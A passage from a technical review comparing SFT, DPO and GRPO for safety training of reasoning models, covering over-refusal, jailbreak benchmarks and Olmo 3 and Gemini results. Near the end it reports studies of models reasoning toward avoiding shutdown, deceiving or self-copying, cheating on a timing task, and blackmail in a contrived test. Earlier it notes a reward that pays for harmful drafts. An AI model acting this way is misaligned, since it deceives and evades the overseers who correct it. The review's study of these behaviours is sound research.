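where λ_KL and λ_H are the weights of the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set both to 1.0, so α is 0.5. If the reference model gives two unsafe answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, training moves them to 0.75 and 0.25. The model is no safer, and its harmful answers are harder to predict.

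This second problem depends on the entropy bonus, which DeepSeek's original formula does not include. Without it, α is 1 and the answers keep their reference probabilities. Advantage collapse can occur without the bonus, so it is the more general problem.

### Giving GRPO a safe answer to learn from

Researchers have proposed several general remedies for advantage collapse besides DAPO's replacement of uniform groups. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists one that adds hints to the prompt until some answers succeed, and proposes another that adjusts the reward statistics. But when Chen and colleagues tried three general-purpose variants of GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the variants' safety errors were between 16.1 and 16.5, slightly worse than plain GRPO's 15.5. A stronger signal may not help much if the model never produces the answer it should learn.

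Starting with SFT is one way to get such answers. If SFT raises the chance of a safe answer from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers rises from 8% to 83%. This may be why SFT followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone. Sun and colleagues also start with SFT on reasoned refusals. Before running GRPO, they then drop the prompts that the model already handles well and choose mostly prompts of moderate difficulty.

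Beacon keeps an imitation term throughout GRPO training. Each harmful prompt comes with a safe reference answer, which the model learns to imitate even when every sampled answer is unsafe. Beacon also drops the quarter of answer pairs with the smallest differences in advantage. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the safety error to 1.9, with over-refusal at 1.2%, but on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B the error was still 16.3.

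The comparison with plain GRPO is uneven because Beacon learns from worked refusals in its reference answers, which plain GRPO doesn't use. SFT followed by GRPO is a closer comparison, but Chen and colleagues don't say which examples they used for SFT.

### Separate rewards for harmless prompts

Rewarding safety alone encourages over-refusal. If refusing a harmless prompt gets a safety score of 1.0 and a helpful reply gets 0.9, the reward favours the refusal.

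Beacon uses the safety score as the reward on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. For example, a refusal that scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty gets a reward of 0.6, while a reply that scores 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. Beacon also adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts, which discourages the model from changing how it answers them.

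Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on Qwen3-8B.

| Version of Beacon | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and reference answers only | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| With the KL penalty on harmless prompts | 7.8% | 80.0% |
| With separate rewards | 6.6% | 79.9% |
| With both | 1.2% | 80.6% |

The separate rewards and the KL penalty each cut over-refusal by about half, and together they almost eliminated it, which is good evidence that they work as a pair. But this doesn't show that they fix ordinary GRPO, which refused only 2.0% of the safe prompts on this model. Most of the over-refusal they removed came from Beacon's other parts. The rate was 10.2% with filtering alone, and adding the reference answers raised it to 14.4%.

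The same experiment gives a safety figure of 2.4 for the version with 14.4% over-refusal. This can't be the four-test average used in the main results, because over-refusal alone would add 3.6 to that average. The over-refusal figures are therefore easier to interpret than the safety figures beside them.

Sun and colleagues protect reasoning more directly. Each of their updates combines a step towards safer answers with a step towards better reasoning, and they remove whatever part of the safety step opposes the reasoning step. Suppose the model had two weights, and the safety step would change them by (2, −1) and the reasoning step by (0, 1). The steps conflict over the second weight, so the corrected safety step is (2, 0). In general, with s for the safety step and g for the reasoning step, the corrected step is

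$$\tilde s=s-\frac{\min(0,\,s\cdot g)}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

If the steps are small, this prevents the safety step from lowering the reasoning reward, but only on the kinds of reasoning problems included in training. When the two steps conflict strongly, the correction also removes much of the safety step, so Sun and colleagues select the reasoning problems that conflict with it least. They report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer and refused fewer harmless requests without losing reasoning ability.

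### DPO and GRPO on the same harmful prompts

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on a model that almost never refused. The researchers started from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, already fine-tuned to answer harmful requests, and trained it on 1,600 harmful prompts. For DPO, the chosen answer to each prompt came from Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B and the rejected answer from the uncensored model.

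The GRPO recipe, QA-LIGN, first used SFT on 500 examples to teach the model to draft an answer, criticise it and write a revision. During GRPO, a language model then graded drafts and revisions using 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each text's score is the lower of its harmlessness score and the average of all three, so a high helpfulness score can't offset a low harmlessness score.

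In the table, attack success is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. The HarmBench prompts use various tricks to get past refusals. False refusals were measured on 200 safe prompts.

| Training | Updates | Attack success, six sets of requests | Attack success, HarmBench | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100 | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO | 800 | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
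| QA-LIGN with GRPO | 100 | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |

After 100 updates each, GRPO was clearly safer than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests. But a GRPO update takes far more computation than a DPO update. With 16 prompts per batch, five answers per prompt and 167 questions per answer, one GRPO update takes about 13,000 calls to the judge by Dineen and colleagues' formula. The comparison with 800 DPO updates is therefore more useful to a developer. In that comparison, the methods were equally safe on the six ordinary sets, DPO resisted the HarmBench attacks better, and GRPO still refused fewer harmless requests.

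Some of DPO's false refusals may come from its chosen answers, which Meta's safety-trained model wrote. That model refused 18.7% of the safe prompts from OR-Bench and 11.0% of those from the other test, and DPO's training included no harmless prompts to correct this tendency. GRPO trained on the same harmful prompts, but its reward also covered helpfulness.

Neither method seems to have made the model worse at maths. QA-LIGN raised the model's GSM8K score by about 4 points, nearly the same gain as DPO with 800 updates.

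QA-LIGN's reward has a flaw that could matter with longer training. If the revision scores higher than the draft, the reward used in GRPO is the sum of the two scores plus ten times the improvement. A draft at 0.8 and a revision at 0.9 give a reward of 2.7. A harmful draft at −0.8 with the same revision gives 17.1, so the model is rewarded more for writing a bad draft first. Dineen and colleagues found harmful material in the drafts after training. They expected more training to remove it, but this formula suggests the opposite. Their safety tests counted only the text after the model's reflection, so harmful drafts did not affect the safety results.

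The experiment changed the reward, the answer format and the SFT stage as well as the update rule, so it shows that the whole QA-LIGN recipe can compete with DPO, but not that GRPO's update is responsible.

### Refusals in the model's own words

A model that usually complies with harmful prompts may still be able to refuse them. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use this ability by telling the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the responses that a safety classifier accepts, remove the instruction, and train the model on the original prompts and these responses with SFT. They also include the model's ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The model writes all the training answers before training begins, so ThinkSafe is an offline method.

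The table uses the same tests as Chen and colleagues' experiments.

| Starting model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |

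On Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses far more than Chen and colleagues' plain GRPO did. Advantage collapse is a plausible explanation. If the remaining failures are on prompts the model almost never refuses, GRPO rarely samples a refusal to reinforce, while ThinkSafe's instruction produces one. On the distilled models, GRPO left fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe did, but the GRPO-trained models refused more harmless prompts and lost some reasoning ability.

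Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison of ThinkSafe and GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, using a KL coefficient of 0.04 for GRPO. GRPO's reward combined the safety classifier's confidence that an answer was safe with a format check. ThinkSafe had a lower safety error (29.7 versus 37.0), but GRPO scored 1.7 points higher in reasoning. ThinkSafe took 3 hours, including generating the answers, and GRPO took 21. Adding a KL penalty on harmless prompts to ThinkSafe lowered its safety error to 26.4 and almost closed the reasoning gap. Results from one small model are not enough to establish which method is better, but they show that fresh answers aren't always worth the extra time.

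The classifier Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training answers and judged harmfulness in the tests, so the model could have learned to satisfy that classifier without becoming safer. Lee and colleagues checked this by filtering the answers with a different classifier, WildGuard, and got nearly the same results.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides remedies for the safety tax into better training data and changes to the training method, such as freezing the weights most important for reasoning. ThinkSafe is in the first group, and its results suggest that it matters whose reasoning the model imitates. Training Qwen3-1.7B on refusals written by a distilled model of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points, while training it on its own refusals lowered the score by less than a point. This fits Shenfeld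 and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training keeps them closer to the original model.

Training on refusals without any reasoning can also make a model worse at reasoning or less safe. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the training refusals, Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's safety error rose from 19.1 to 33.7. ThinkSafe still depends on earlier safety training, because a base model that has never learned to refuse may not produce good refusals when told to.

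### From refusing to answering safely

The experiments so far mostly treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request. This works less well for requests that could be either innocent or dangerous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about how to ignite fireworks, which could come from someone preparing a display or someone building explosives. The o3 model, trained to either comply or refuse, gave full technical details when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when a request for the same information sounded more suspicious.

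Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed the reward. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to refuse. The new training uses two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each giving a score from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

$$r=h\times s$$

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 and 1.0, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 0.7 and 0.95. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.67, so training favours the general answer. The helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, so even when the model can't answer at all, it gets a higher reward for saying something useful. Beacon's reward for harmful prompts considers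 only safety, so it doesn't encourage this.

OpenAI tested this with two models that had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise identical training data. One learned to refuse and the other to give safe completions. People then compared the models' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per comparison.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
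|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |

Safe completions were much more helpful and no less safe, and the share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Reviewers did not see OpenAI's content policy. This matters because the company had also relaxed that policy to allow general information about some illicit topics, and a grader using the new policy could have favoured the model trained to follow it.

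Automatic grading on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. The new training improved safety on ambiguous requests and kept it about level on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Unsafe answers did become slightly more common on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less severe. On malicious requests overall, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, partly because bare refusals get the lowest mark on that scale and the new reward discourages them.

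In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the SFT examples changed too. Before reinforcement learning began, the new examples had already trained the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer and a refusal with alternatives. A version with the new examples and the old reward would have shown how much each change contributed. The experiment also isn't evidence that GRPO or PPO works better than DPO, since a developer could use the same product of scores to choose DPO's preference pairs.

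## Using the recipes in sequence

Developers often run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so it matters what each stage adds or removes. This order comes from Tülu 3, released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later family of models from the same institute, which released a checkpoint from the end of every stage. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The 7-billion-parameter Think model went through these stages.

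| Stage | Training data | Source of the answers | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | 150,000 preference pairs | Qwen3 32B (chosen) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 105,000 prompts | The model itself | 10⁻⁶ |

The last stage used GRPO without a KL penalty and with several changes from *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO. Checkers marked answers to maths, code and constraint tasks, and a language model graded chat answers.

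### Scores after each stage

The scores below are for the 7B models, averaged over three evaluation runs. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and the safety score is the average of six tests.

| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
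| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

In the Think model, DPO improved competition maths, code and chat, but slightly lowered MATH and both constraint scores. RL then raised the constraint scores by 12 to 13 points and left code unchanged. In the Instruct model, DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, and RL then lowered it by 2.4 points. Code improved only during RL. Repeated evaluations of one model vary by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, so the Instruct model's drop is probably real, but the Think model's 1.5-point rise could be chance.

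DPO changed the Instruct model more, but that model started much lower in maths, and its DPO stage used 260,000 pairs and a learning rate 12.5 times as high. RL's contribution also varies between model families. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that RL raised the average of ten tests by only 0.6 to 2.1 points in the institute's previous-generation models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

### What the safety average hides

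The 7B Instruct model's refusals changed during DPO, although its safety average stayed almost the same. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in the same style. DoAnythingNow consists of harmful requests embedded in instructions to ignore the rules.

| Measure | Instruct 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
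| DoAnythingNow, refused | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

After DPO, the 7B model's refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmful requests fell by 8.4 points, and its answer rate on the harmless ones rose by 8.3. WildJailbreak's contribution to the safety average is the mean of these two rates, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The 32B model lost 32 points on the harmful requests and gained less than 13 on the harmless ones. Both models nevertheless became safer on HarmBench, so DPO's effect was not the simple loss of refusals seen in Lu and colleagues' early checkpoints.

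Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen answers, may explain part of this pattern. With its reasoning switched off, it refuses only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones, and DPO moved both Instruct models in that direction. The HarmBench results fit this explanation less well, because Qwen3 32B scores 77.3, lower than either Instruct model did before DPO. But if Qwen3 32B refuses plainly harmful requests more often than Qwen3 0.6B does, the pairs would still favour refusing them.

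The 7B Think model changed in the opposite direction. It refused 23.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests after SFT, 27.5% after DPO and 39.0% after RL, and it answered about 99% of the harmless ones throughout.

### Why stage scores don't rank the methods

The stages of Olmo 3 are not a controlled comparison, because the prompts, the source of the answers, the reward, the learning rate and the amount of computation all changed along with the update rule. For example, the Think model's IFEval score rose after RL, but about 29% of the RL prompts contained constraints scored by a checker, whereas the DPO pairs only contrasted a strong model's answers with a weak model's. The checker could explain the whole gain. In Yamashita and colleagues' experiments, online DPO with a constraint checker did at least about as well as GRPO.

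The order of the stages also affects how much each one appears to contribute, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. A Think model that scores 94.4 on MATH after SFT has little room to improve in later stages, and in a different order the same improvement might be attributed to a different method.

RL took far more computation than DPO for the 32B Think model. Testing a full range of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. The first RL run took about five days on 224 GPUs, and the institute later continued it for another 21 days.

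Ettinger and colleagues also chose checkpoints partly by benchmark score and did not always pick the highest-scoring one. To keep the Instruct models' answers short, they removed chat preference pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered maths scores after DPO but led to a better model after RL. They suggest that the 7B model made better use of the limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer during RL because it had learned to be concise. The scores in the DPO column are therefore lower than DPO alone could have achieved.

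### Starting RL from SFT or from DPO

Two smaller experiments in *Olmo 3* come closer to a controlled comparison. The first started from an early 7B Think checkpoint. Further SFT on the answers that Qwen3 32B had written for the DPO pairs lowered the average of ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, with losses on every test. DPO, which contrasted the same answers with those of Qwen3 0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen answers were weaker than the SFT data the model had already seen, so imitating them did harm, while the model could still learn from the contrast. The learning rate may also explain some of the gap. SFT's rate was 625 times DPO's in the final recipe, and if the difference was similar here, SFT would have been able to change the model much more.

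The second experiment ran 1,000 RL updates from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
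| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

Using SFT, DPO and RL in sequence gave the highest average. RL added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 directly after SFT, so the model that had been through DPO finished higher because it started higher. These figures don't support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that RL brings greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT.

The gains from DPO and RL also overlap. On AIME 2025, RL added 4.8 points to the SFT model but only 1.5 to the DPO model. On IFEval, which RL trained for directly, RL produced almost the same score from both starting points. RL after DPO lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 1.7 points.

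The 2.2-point advantage of including DPO is larger than evaluation noise, since the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. But a third of the advantage comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the tests, and the scores don't show how much a repeated training run would differ. Differences in the prompts probably don't explain the advantage. Each RL run left out prompts that its starting model found too easy, but the SFT model did about as well with the prompts selected for the DPO model as with its own.

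Starting from the DPO checkpoint may also have made advantage collapse rarer on hard problems. On AIME, the DPO checkpoint was more likely than the SFT checkpoint to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, even though its outputs had lower entropy. Lower entropy therefore doesn't always mean that a model can find fewer solutions.

The comparison did not include RL followed by DPO, so it supports adding a DPO stage but doesn't show that DPO should come first. It also did not measure safety, so it doesn't show whether the DPO stage protected or weakened refusals during RL.

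### When a stage stops

The apparent effect of a training stage can depend on how long it runs. Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 RL updates, and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is the same run continued to 2,300 updates.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 updates | RL, 2,300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
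| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

RL seemed to have raised the safety score by 3.5 points after 750 updates, but after 2,300 the increase was 18.3 points and the model had lost all of its AlpacaEval gain from DPO. During the extra training, refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful requests rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and refusals of its harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 7.7%. The RL data had no safety category, but some of its chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, which included harmful requests. The judge may have given refusals higher scores on those prompts.

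In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7B Think model on 76 tasks, using GPT-4o to identify reasoning that favoured behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, deceiving people or making copies of itself. The share of answers with such reasoning was 25.0% after SFT, 38.2% after DPO, 46.1% after 200 RL updates and 11.8% at the end. A developer who stopped at 200 updates would have concluded that RL made such reasoning more common.

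The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise. Between SFT and the final model, results improved on 13 tasks and worsened on 3. Between SFT and DPO, they worsened on 18 and improved on 8, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of answers at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, while the model averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during RL, so the judges probably often scored unfinished reasoning.

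### Gemini with SFT alone

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a short research update from June 2026, suggests that the stages after SFT sometimes change safety very little. The company's interpretability team applied only SFT, using Gemini's data mixture, to the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models.

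The team measured harmful response rates and over-refusal. It also posed ethical dilemmas adapted from Petri, an automated tool for testing model behaviour, and recorded how often the models chose wrongly or recognised that they were being tested. In a programming task, the models had to speed up code and could cheat on the timing. The team also used the ODCV benchmark, which tests whether AI agents break rules to reach a target. Automated raters looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from Google AI Studio users.

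The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" results on these evaluations, which surprised the team. The team warned against applying the finding to other model families and noted that future Gemini models may differ. In Olmo 3 Think 32B, by contrast, the safety score rose sharply when RL ran for longer.

*Value Drifts* (2025) offers a partial explanation from outside Gemini. SFT largely set the values that models expressed, and DPO-style training on widely used preference data hardly changed them because the chosen and rejected answers expressed similar values. Pairs with a deliberately wide difference in values could override those set by SFT. A stage may therefore change little because its data provides little training signal on that subject.

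The Gemini comparison did not include a model without SFT, so it can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pre-training. It also can't show that RL cannot change safety. One commenter on the post suggested that Gemini's safety RL may be weak.

SFT can also pass on unwanted effects of another model's RL. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the model that had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. With Olmo 3's original answers, these traits largely disappeared. Filtering out the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the doubts.

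If the model that wrote Gemini's SFT answers had been trained with RL, some of an SFT-only Gemini's refusals could come from that earlier training. The same applies to Olmo 3, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the safety answers in the Think models' SFT data. R1's final GRPO stage rewarded harmlessness, so even the scores in the SFT column may partly reflect GRPO.
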